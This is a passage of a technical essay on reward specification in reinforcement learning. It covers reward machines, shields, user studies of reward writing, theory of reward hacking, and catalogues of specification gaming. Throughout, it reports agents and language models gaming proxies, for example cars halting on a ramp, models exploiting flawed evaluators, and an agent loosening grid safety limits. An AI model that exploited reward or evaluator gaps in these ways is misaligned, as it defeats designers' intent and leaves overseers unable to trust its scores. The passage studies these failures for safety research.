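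The RM-VLM test compares generated machines with an expert's only by the sequences they accept, so it can miss a bad division of the task. A machine with a separate state for each coffee station can accept the same sequences as one with a single "has coffee" state. But if a program derives one option from each pair of states, only the machine with separate states lets the robot choose a station.

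### What the division buys

The strongest argument for dividing a task is that the agent learns faster. In Parr and Russell's maze, an agent with a partial program reached a level of performance in 270,000 steps that took an ordinary learner 9 million, and the ordinary learner was still behind after 20 million. Parr and Russell acknowledge that this difference reflects the knowledge they put into the program. When Dietterich rewrote the program for MAXQ, the agent learned about ten times as fast as an ordinary learner, although he couldn't tell whether it had reached a recursively optimal policy.

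Most of MAXQ's advantage in his other tests came from letting subtasks ignore irrelevant information. "Navigate", for example, can ignore the passenger's destination and whether there is a passenger at all. With such simplifications, the taxi agent had to store 632 values instead of 3,000. Without them, MAXQ learned more slowly than the ordinary method.

This makes the loss of optimality hard to avoid. For example, the right door out of a room depends on where the goal is. A subtask that ignores the goal can be reused for every goal, but it will sometimes use the wrong door. Taking the goal into account lets it choose correctly, but then it has to learn about many more situations. Dietterich prefers to start with the subtask that ignores the goal and relax that restriction where performance suffers.

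A strict hierarchy of subtasks can be relaxed by letting the agent reconsider its choice at every step. In one test, a taxi's passenger changed destination 30% of the time, just after setting off. Under the strict hierarchy, the taxi responded slowly because it had to finish one subtask before starting another. It reached the best score the hierarchy allowed in about 40,000 steps, half as many as an ordinary learner needed for the same score, but the ordinary learner went on to do better. When the taxi gradually switched to reconsidering at every step, it also reached the optimal score, without extra exploration. In a separate navigation task, reconsidering helped, but the agent still fell slightly short of the optimum.

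Local rewards are also easier to check. "Navigate" has 25 squares and four targets, so a reviewer can test all 100 combinations, whereas the whole taxi task has 500 states. If a delivery fails, the reviewer can narrow down the fault by checking which subtask was running. But a robot that always uses the near coffee machine would pass separate checks of "get coffee" and "go to the office". To find that gap, the reviewer has to compare the divided policy with one trained on the whole task. This is feasible on a small map but much harder on the long tasks that most need dividing.

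## The argument that structure moves the burden

A reward machine with no proposition for decorations lets a robot break them, just as a plain reward with no penalty for vases does. This suggests that, in general, structure moves the designer's burden but doesn't remove it. The argument has three steps.

1. A specification written over propositions gives the same reward to any two histories with the same labels.
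2. The designer ranks some of those histories differently.
3. An agent that maximises reward has no reason to choose the better history, and will choose the worse one if it is quicker.

The conclusion is that the designer must already have put every condition that matters into the vocabulary, the detectors or the subtasks.

### Same labels, same reward

The first step is a theorem for simple reward machines, whose rewards depend only on the machine's state and the labels. Take two histories in which the labelling function returns the same sequence $\sigma_0, \sigma_1, \dots$ Both start the machine in $u_0$. If the machine is in the same state $u_t$ in both histories at step $t$, then

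$$u_{t+1} = \delta_u(u_t, \sigma_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{t+1} = \delta_r(u_t, \sigma_t)$$

are also the same in both, because neither function has any other input. By induction, the machine goes through the same states and gives the same rewards from start to finish, so the returns are equal for any discount factor. When outcomes are random, two policies that produce each label sequence with the same probability have the same expected return.

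The proof also covers machines with counters or a stack, as long as only the labels, meaning the detectors' outputs, change the counters or stack. It covers temporal-logic formulas because their truth depends only on which propositions are labeled true at each step. In all these cases, a false detection of coffee has the same effect as a correct one.

Plain rewards have the same limitation for any variable they leave out.

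### Whether the difference matters

The second step is not a theorem. Most of the differences that labels leave out are ones the designer is happy to ignore, such as which side of the corridor the robot walked on. On a five-by-five board, the designer could give every square its own proposition, and the labels would then record everything that happened. (They still couldn't record anything that the simulator's state leaves out.)

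In a real building, the list of conditions has no obvious end, so the labels probably hide something that matters. But this depends on the building and on what the designer wants, so we can't tell from the form of the specification.

### From a tie to a worse choice

The third step needs a small correction. Two histories with the same labels have the same number of steps, so neither can be quicker, and the harm comes instead from a third history. Suppose the vocabulary for the coffee task has no proposition for decorations, and $\gamma = 0.9$ as before.

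| History | Coffee at step | Decoration broken at step | Office at step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | never | 12 | 0.282 |
| Careless, with four wasted steps | 2 | 4 | 12 | 0.282 |
| Careless and direct | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.430 |

The careful robot and the careless robot that wastes time produce the same labels, so they score the same. A careless robot that doesn't waste time scores higher than both. With the formula $\mathsf{F}(\text{coffee} \land \mathsf{F}\,\text{office})$ and no discounting, all three histories satisfy the task, and which one the robot learns to produce depends on the learning algorithm.

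If the careful route were also the shortest, leaving the decorations out of the specification would do no harm under the discounted reward. The conclusion is therefore slightly too broad. The designer has to cover only the conditions that the agent can break without losing reward, and can sometimes cover them outside the specification, for example by locking a door.

A designer who names a condition must also make the reward machine use that proposition in the right transitions, and an agent may still satisfy a clause vacuously. In a hierarchy, a recursively optimal policy can use the wrong coffee machine even when the reward for the whole task is correct.

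### Rewards over raw states

The proof doesn't apply to the general version of a reward machine, whose rewards can depend on details that no proposition records. In the coffee task, the reward function for $u_1$ could subtract 0.3 whenever a decoration breaks. The careful robot would still earn 0.282, while the careless time-waster would earn 0.086, although their labels are the same.

This brings back an ordinary hand-written reward, with its usual problems. A designer who forgot the decorations when choosing propositions could easily forget them here too. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine with a single state can express any Markov reward, so every badly designed reward in the driving audit could be written as one.

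### Some burden, or the same burden

The argument that structure moves the burden has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that some burden always remains, because if a condition matters and the agent could gain by breaking it, somebody has to write it down or protect it in another way. The strong version is that the total burden never falls, because any work saved in one place comes back in another.

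The argument supports only the weak claim, because it concerns which histories a single specification can tell apart, not how much work one specification takes to write compared with another.

The coffee task casts doubt on the strong claim. The designer has to remember the decorations with or without structure, but only the plain reward also needs a large enough penalty. Structure saves little work here, because a penalty of 1 would protect the decorations on any map.

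Structure can also add work. Dietterich, for example, had to define the end of each subtask more carefully than the original maze program required. Whether structure increases or reduces the total work therefore has to be measured case by case.

### Decisions that people can see

A list of eight propositions is short enough for a reviewer to read in a meeting and ask what is missing. The proof also suggests a more systematic check. A program could group an agent's runs by their labels and show the designer pairs of runs from the same group. If the designer clearly prefers one run in a pair, the specification has a gap. This check only catches differences that appear in the runs and that the designer notices.

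Being able to see a decision doesn't guarantee that anyone will spot a mistake in it, as the capture-the-flag experiment showed.

Structure can make a fault easier to find and repair. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, trained a cart to balance a pole while moving to region A on the left, then to region B on the right, where it had to stay. Their reward machine gave a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step once the cart reached A, and 10 per step in B. In some of the ten training runs, the cart never went on to B and earned about 800 per episode, whereas finishing the task earned about 3,000. Finishing earned more, so the failure was due to weak optimisation, but the steady reward after A made it easy to get stuck there.

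They added a second machine that ended the episode if the cart stayed left of centre for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. All ten runs then reached about 3,000. The repair was easy to state because the task was already divided into stages, but a person had to notice the problem and write the new rule. The new rule also has a loophole, because a cart that waited just right of centre, short of B, would presumably keep earning 2 per step.

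### Safety rules enforced apart from the reward

A designer can also take safety rules out of the reward and enforce them with a shield, a program that blocks any action that could lead the agent to break a rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from a safety rule in temporal logic, labels for the environment's states, and a rough model of how those labels can change.

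A program combines the rule and the model into a game between the agent and its environment. It marks every state in which the rule is broken. Then it marks every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state, whatever the agent does, and repeats this step until it finds no new states to mark. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the game out of the marked states. It can give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it.

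Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and the outflow may be zero. The valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds, so opening it can add 6 litres before it can be closed. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. The program calculated that threshold; the written rule covers only the tank's limits and the three-second wait.

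Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the model is right, the agent never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards. They also prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to, given what the model leaves uncertain.

For the coffee robot, a shield could enforce "never break a decoration", and the reward could go back to 1 for a delivery and 0 for everything else. The same shield would work for delivering mail or patrolling the corners. A mistake in any of those rewards could still waste the robot's time, but it couldn't make the robot break a decoration. This is probably the best argument that structure can reduce the total burden, because the designer writes the rule once and never has to weigh it against the task.

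But a shield also depends on labels, and it can't protect decorations that the labels don't record. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) stress in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield's guarantees hold only relative to the model, which the designer must also get right. A shield also can't make the robot deliver anything, because no finite stretch of idleness violates "eventually deliver the coffee". If the shield replaces unsafe actions without penalising the agent for choosing them, the agent may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

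In one test, a delivery drone shared a grid with a second drone. The shield used a model in which the second drone was trying to hit the first. The shielded agent never collided with anything and learned much faster than an unshielded one, which eventually reached a similar reward after many collisions.

A designer may allow a small risk when absolute safety is impossible or would give up too much reward. In another test, wind could push the drone into a building. A shield that allowed no risk sent it the long way round, while shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps let it fly between the buildings and collect more reward. The designer again has to choose a number, in this case the acceptable level of risk.

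That number may not limit the agent's total risk. Könighofer and colleagues describe a task with four steps and a risk limit of 10%. At each step, the agent can take a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could still choose the safe action at every later step. An agent that takes the risky action all four times has a $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$ chance of disaster. A stricter shield could track the risks already taken, but such shields tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

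### Dividing the work

The clearest evidence against the strong claim comes from an experiment with people. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) compared two ways of setting the weights in a reward. In the usual method, a person looks for one set of weights that works in every training environment, and fixing the behavior in one environment often breaks it in another. In the paper's method, the person writes a separate reward for each environment, and a program combines them.

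The program treats each written reward as evidence about a single true reward with weights $\theta$. If $\tilde\theta_i$ is the reward written for environment $i$, and $\xi_i$ is the best trajectory there under $\tilde\theta_i$, then

$$P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, R(\xi_i; \theta)\big),$$

where $R(\xi_i;\theta)$ is the true reward of that trajectory and $\beta$ says how reliable the designer is. The program multiplies these probabilities across environments, together with a prior, and plans with the average of the resulting distribution over $\theta$. An environment with no vase provides no evidence about the weight for vases, but another environment can supply it.

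Thirty people set weights for a grid world and 60 did so for a robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Everyone wrote both separate rewards and a single joint reward for the same environments. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time, and people rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. In new environments, the reward combined from the separate ones had 69.8% less regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best possible plan under the true reward. The combined reward still had lower regret when the researchers applied the same kind of inference to the joint reward, so the inference doesn't explain the whole gain.

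Further experiments in the grid world, with 80 people in each, showed when dividing the work helps:

- It helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With two or all five, the methods did about equally well.
- It saved a significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine. Regret was lower overall.
- When few rewards produced the right path in an individual environment, the improvement in regret was no longer significant.

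This is good evidence that setting weights can take less work, which is enough to refute the strong claim as a universal rule. It doesn't count against the weak claim, because the researchers supplied the features and showed participants the desired path. If the list of features had left out the vase, all the separate rewards would have left it out too. The study also divided the design work by environment, so it doesn't show that dividing a task into stages or subtasks would save a designer any work.

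Shi and Knox also reduce the work of setting weights by asking a person which of two invented trajectories is better. Each answer rules out part of the remaining range of weights, so the number of questions grows linearly with the number of reward terms but only logarithmically with the precision required. People still have to choose the terms. In their driving example, peak acceleration or jerk stands in for collisions. By that measure, a car that bumps a cyclist at walking pace could score better than one that brakes hard to avoid her.

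### What people manage to write

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison of structured and plain specifications. The researchers showed people without AI expertise a video of a robot and asked them to specify its behaviour both as a goal, which is a list of facts that should be true at the end, and as a table of rewards. A goal is a very simple structured specification, with propositions and no numbers.

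| Version of the study | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study, three tasks | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also marked when facts stopped being true | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| One task, with rewards for facts only | 15 | 67% | 67% |

In the main study, people often listed facts that were true only partway through the task, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot later put it down. They were trying to describe a sequence, which a goal can't express but a reward machine can. Writing goals took less time (82 seconds versus 149) and less effort, and most people preferred it. So the structured form reduced the work without clearly improving accuracy. The samples were small, and each task came with a ready-made list of six or seven facts, so nobody had to think of a missing one.

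In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025) assigned 409 people to four ways of programming a simulated household robot. Step-by-step programs were correct 72% of the time and "if this happens, do that" rules 68%. When people specified only goals, 60% of programs were correct. This fell to 51% when people also had to choose the vocabulary, meaning the states and actions the robot should consider. About half of the people who got it wrong had left out states or actions that the robot needed. The time people took didn't differ significantly.

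The goals-only version avoided those omissions by including every state and action automatically. Ayalew and colleagues describe this as turning a mental burden into a computational one. The burden did move, but the computer handled it easily, with the median time to compute a policy rising only from 0.008 to 0.047 seconds. The computer could take on this work because the researchers had already listed everything that could happen in a four-room house, and every user could reuse that list.

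No published study appears to have compared the mistakes people make when they write the same tasks both as plain rewards and as reward machines or temporal-logic formulas. Rani and colleagues knew of no earlier comparison like theirs and left reward machines to future work. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) found that agents learned better policies faster from temporal-logic rewards than from heuristic ones, but it did not test how well people wrote either kind. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), people rated agents trained on hierarchical and flat rewards, but language models had written both kinds.

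## How stronger optimisation makes a gap matter

A specification gap does harm only when an agent finds behaviour that exploits it. Better training can help the agent find that behaviour and so make it worse at the real task, as happened with a robot whose detector misidentified a red wastebasket as a coffee machine.

### When two rewards are hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward with a true reward, meaning one that matches the intended objective. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

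$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. This condition is stricter than having a specification gap, because it excludes cases where the two policies tie on either return.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives reward only for a clean attic.

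| Rooms cleaned | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |

A robot that switches from the first policy to the second gains proxy reward and leaves the house dirtier. If it could choose only between the first and third policies, the rewards would be unhackable.

Now suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom. Over all eight combinations of rooms, this proxy is unhackable. It leaves out only the kitchen, so a robot that cleans more rooms never gets a lower proxy return. But the rewards become hackable again if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic half of the time has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 1.5. Cleaning only the attic returns 1 under both, which is a higher proxy return but a lower true return.

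Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any finite environment, two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return.

The reason is that expected return is linear in how often the agent does each thing. If $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, then

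$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward has a direction in which return rises fastest. If the directions of two rewards differ, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. Stochastic policies fill a solid region, so the agent can take that step from any point inside it. Such steps are still possible when the agent is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because those sets also contain solid regions. The theorem also applies to reward machines, because their reward is Markov once the state includes the machine's state.

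For a finite set of policies, the result reverses, and a useful unhackable proxy always exists. The construction gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. Just before the first pair of policies changes order, the two tie, and the reward at that point can serve as the proxy because it creates a tie without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem missed. The policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, or every pair would tie at once. Because the construction starts from the true reward, a designer who doesn't have that reward can't use it.

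The same paper extends the argument to an agent that has the right reward but plans with a slightly wrong model of the world. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's transition probabilities are off by at most 0.01. With $\gamma = 0.9$, where the maximum return is 10, if the model rates one policy more than 0.83 above another, the second can't be more than 0.83 better in reality. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit rises to about 50 out of 100, because small errors have more time to add up when the agent looks further ahead.

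A proxy reward can be hackable without being hacked in practice. The definition counts reversals that are tiny or that no training run would ever encounter. It also counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which are mostly harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change in the process. How often training leads to a harmful reversal is an empirical question.

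### Nine proxies and larger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how stronger optimisation affects agents trained on misspecified rewards. They used four simulators: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, the blood glucose of a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on a separate true reward. In their main experiment, they varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

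| Simulator | How the proxy differs from the true reward | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
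| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

With the average-speed proxy, behaviour changed suddenly as the agent's network grew. The agent controls some of the cars in a simulation where cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. Agents with small networks merged their cars, which slowed the traffic a little. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

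Some invented numbers show why this raises the reward. Suppose there are ten cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the eleventh car merges, all eleven travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other ten travel at 25, and the average speed rises to $250/11 \approx 22.7$. Over a one-kilometre trip, everyone's commute takes 50 seconds if the eleventh car merges. If it waits for an hour, the average commute is about six minutes.

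Pan and colleagues also varied three other things:

- **Training time.** In Riverraid, longer training on the smooth-movement proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. (The table marks this proxy as harmless, presumably because it records the effect of network size.)
- **Action resolution.** They rounded the traffic agent's accelerations more or less coarsely. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.
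- **Observation quality.** More random testing gave the COVID-19 agent better information. Its proxy reward hardly changed, and its true reward fell slightly.

In most cases the proxy and true returns were positively correlated across runs, even for fully trained agents, so the proxies weren't absurd. The shifts also came with little warning, and an engineer who extrapolated from smaller agents would have missed them. The researchers tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, but each of the three detectors they tested did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

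The researchers made these proxies wrong on purpose, so five failures out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The glucose result also depends on the debatable choice of treatment cost as the "true" reward. The larger agents failed by giving patients more insulin and reducing their health risk. A later study of the same simulator made health the true reward and put the cost of insulin in the proxy. The traffic results are more convincing, since hardly anyone would want cars stuck on a ramp.

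### Why the true reward rises before it falls

This pattern of early gains and later losses is the usual form of Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain it geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In a finite environment, the possible visit counts form a convex shape with flat faces. A steadily improving agent first moves through the inside of the shape in the direction of the proxy reward. The true return also rises if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. When the agent reaches a face, it can't continue in that direction, so it moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true return.

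The robot that divides ten hours between deliveries and upkeep can illustrate this. Its reward now includes both jobs but swaps their weights, whereas the reward in the earlier theorem on omitted attributes left out upkeep. The true return is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $2x + y$, where $x$ is hours of deliveries and $y$ is hours of upkeep. The robot starts with half an hour of each.

| Stage | Deliveries | Upkeep | Proxy | True return |
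|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All ten hours in use | 6.5 | 3.5 | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

While the robot has spare hours, it spends more time on both jobs, and both returns rise. Once the hours run out, it can raise the proxy return only by taking time from upkeep.

This suggests a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. Training should stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example, $\theta$ is 36.9 degrees and the vector's length is $\sqrt5$, so the threshold is $0.6 \times 2.24 \approx 1.34$. The first leg gains 2.24 per unit of distance and the second only 0.71, so training stops at the corner, where the robot's true return is 13.5.

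Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule prevents any drop, provided the bound on the angle is correct. They tested it on small, randomly generated tasks, mostly grids, trees and random networks of states. Without the rule, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. With it, this never happened. (The rewards were random too, so 19.3% says little about rewards that people design.)

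The rule sacrifices return because it guards against every true reward within the angle. If the true return in the example were $3x + 2y$, which is only about 7 degrees from the proxy, continuing past the corner would have raised it from 26.5 to 30. In the experiments, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of environment. The designer also has to know roughly how wrong the proxy is. A designer who underestimates the angle may get no protection, and someone who has forgotten a condition will probably underestimate it.

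### Staying near familiar behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that hackability is too strict to be useful, since almost every proxy is hackable. In their account, designers choose a proxy because it correlates with success in the behaviour they have in mind, so the definition includes a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

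The definition also suggests a remedy. A correlated proxy has one part that follows the true reward and another that is unrelated to it. To profit from the unrelated part, the agent has to change which states it visits. A penalty on that change limits the damage. If $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ are the agent's average gains per step over the base policy, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, then

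$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how much the agent's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 0.5 and $\chi^2 = 0.36$, the true gain is at least 0.175. If the same proxy gain required $\chi^2 = 1$, the bound would be negative, so it would not guarantee any improvement.

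Developers of language models often use a different penalty, which compares the actions two policies choose in each state. This penalty can miss slow drift. In the glucose simulator, an agent that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in three of Pan's simulators and in the tomato-watering world from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The table gives true returns, where higher is better. Returns for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

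| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID-19 | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented hacking in all four environments. It achieved most of the available improvement in traffic and glucose, but only about a ninth of it in the COVID-19 simulator. These figures use the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward in each environment, and a designer wouldn't have the true reward to choose by. A weight can be derived from the theory, but calculating it requires $r$, and so some knowledge of the true reward. The method also requires a decent base policy, and it rules out any action that policy never takes, however good.

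Another approach is to discount rewards that look unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives less weight to a reward when several value estimates disagree or when human raters do, and reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents. The method relies on wrong rewards also being uncertain, which is doubtful for hand-written rewards because a formula that omits the vase gives the same number every time.

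### How much a designer would have to write

These experiments involve limited agents. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask what happens when an extremely capable agent maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. They compare two robots that act without knowing what the designer wants. One follows a random policy and falls over, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximises a random *reward*, and it might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ set between the performance levels of these two robots.

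Their main theorem gives the least information that a written reward must contain about the true one if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$\text{bits needed} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left(V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{q} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-q}\right).$$

The number $q$ is slightly above the average true reward from maximising a random reward. The number $p$ is the chance that a capable agent aiming for the easiest outcome can bring it about, averaged over possible environments. The value of $p$ matters because the agent may be unable to reach the one safe outcome a designer names. The reward then has to identify a second choice, a third, and so on.

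If $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $q = 0.001$, the bracket is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the reward has to carry about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. A hand-written reward of 10,000 characters carries at most 80,000 bits, which is far too few, but a large set of human judgements might carry enough. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be much larger, with millions or billions of outcomes that each take terabytes to describe. For that to hold, safe outcomes must be extraordinarily rare.

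The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent then knows the environment and maximises the reward completely.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent of each other, and of which outcomes the agent can reach.

The independence of outcomes is the weakest of these assumptions. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent that manages a power grid reduces the number of recorded outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger shutdowns. A single rule against changing those limits would exclude a vast number of bad outcomes, but if rewards are independent, the designer must handle each outcome separately. A second theorem covers outcomes in groups that share a reward, but it still assumes that one group's reward gives no information about another's. Real preferences have much more structure.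 The result is best read as a warning about rewards that specify what is acceptable case by case.

The paper also proves that, however few bits the designer supplies, some combination of reward and limit on optimisation lets the agent do better than the best uninformed policy, as long as the uninformed policies aren't all equally good in practice. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that reward or limit.

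### Whether understanding the intention helps

An agent trained from scratch in the traffic simulator has no background knowledge of why people commute. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about commuting, and a more capable one may be better at inferring what the designer meant. If so, greater capability could make a specification gap matter less.

Some recent experiments support this. *SpecBench* (2026) measured how much worse coding agents did on hidden tests than on the tests they could see. Stronger models had smaller gaps, apparently because they implemented the specification as intended instead of fitting each visible test. Even the strongest had some gap. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less, and a better reward reduced hacking further. The lowest rate, for a 32-billion-parameter model with the better reward, was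 still 11.9%.

By contrast, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that hacking appeared only above a certain model size, and that its measure of hacking rose from 0.48 at 7 billion parameters to 0.65 at 14 billion. Hacking appeared only in models that showed some understanding of how the flawed evaluator worked. The ability that helps a model infer the designer's intent may also help it detect where the score departs from that intent.

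Differences in training may explain part of this disagreement. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that comparing hacking rates across models doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in training, prompts and architecture. It cites a closer comparison within one family, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases on a tool-use benchmark and a version with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. One pair of models is weak evidence, but the result fits with *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tested language models in the *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Training them directly on the visible reward reliably raised that reward, but didn't improve hidden safety performance and sometimes made it worse.

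A better grasp of intent should therefore help most when training gives the model a reason to use it. This could be the case if the model follows a written request without further training on the score, if training keeps it close to a policy that already does what people want, or if the people or programs giving feedback check the intended outcome itself. Reinforcement learning on a fixed, hand-written reward provides no such reason. A model may understand that nobody wants the decorations broken, but if the reward leaves them out, the route that breaks them still earns more.

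## Where written encodings have failed in practice

Pan and colleagues deliberately made their nine proxy rewards wrong. For evidence of unplanned failures, researchers usually turn to catalogues of specification gaming. These catalogues provide good evidence of how written rewards and tests fail, but very little evidence of how often they do.

### How a case gets into a catalogue

One catalogue comes from digital evolution, a method in which a program scores many candidate designs, keeps the best, copies them with random changes and repeats. A researcher usually writes the scoring rule, called a fitness function, much as a designer writes a reward. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked people on the field's mailing lists for stories of surprising results. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest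 hits" collection. Some of the 32 are happy surprises rather than failures.

The other main catalogue, Victoria Krakovna's list, combines older lists with cases people send in through a public form. Krakovna checks that each case is gaming and not just odd behaviour. The list had 30 cases in April 2018 and around 60 two years later. AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* puts the number at over 70.

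An undated copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries. At least 14 of them come from Lehman's collection, so the two totals can't be added. Six involve rewards learned from human feedback or example images rather than written by hand. Many of the sources are published papers, but a tweet is the source for the entry about a robot vacuum cleaner that drove backwards because it had no bumper sensors at the back.

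The catalogues leave out experiments that went as planned, so they can't show how often gaming occurs. Sixty cases could come from 600 experiments or from 600,000. The catalogues also miss cases of gaming. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers tend to treat such results as a nuisance, fix the bug and move on, and gaming that nobody notices can't be reported. The mix of cases is also an unreliable guide to how common each kind of gaming is. About 18 of the 62 entries involve a bug in a simulator or a game, partly because researchers do so much of their training in simulators and games.

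Estimating how often specifications fail requires a sample chosen without looking for gaming. The driving audit is a small sample of this kind. It found many faulty rewards but no blatant loophole that a car had learned to exploit, so serious specification gaps may be much more common than memorable stories about them.

### Eight failures, sorted by fault

| Task | What the designer scored | What happened | Fault |
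|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a sorting program | Whether the output is in order | The program output an empty list | A degenerate result passes the test |
| Play soccer | Touching the ball | The robot vibrated against the ball | The agent can repeat the bonus |
| Play the video game Road Runner | Points in the game | The agent killed itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2 | An early exit avoids a loss |
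| Stop an aircraft as it lands | Low stress on the aircraft and pilot | The brakes applied an enormous force, which the simulator recorded as zero | False assumption about the simulator |
| Jump | Height of the block that started lowest | A tall creature flipped over | Measurement in the wrong place |
| Repair a program without running too long | Processor time | The program slept forever | Measurement of the wrong quantity |
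| Keep digital organisms from replicating faster | Replication speed in a separate test | The organisms stopped replicating during the test | The test differs from real use |
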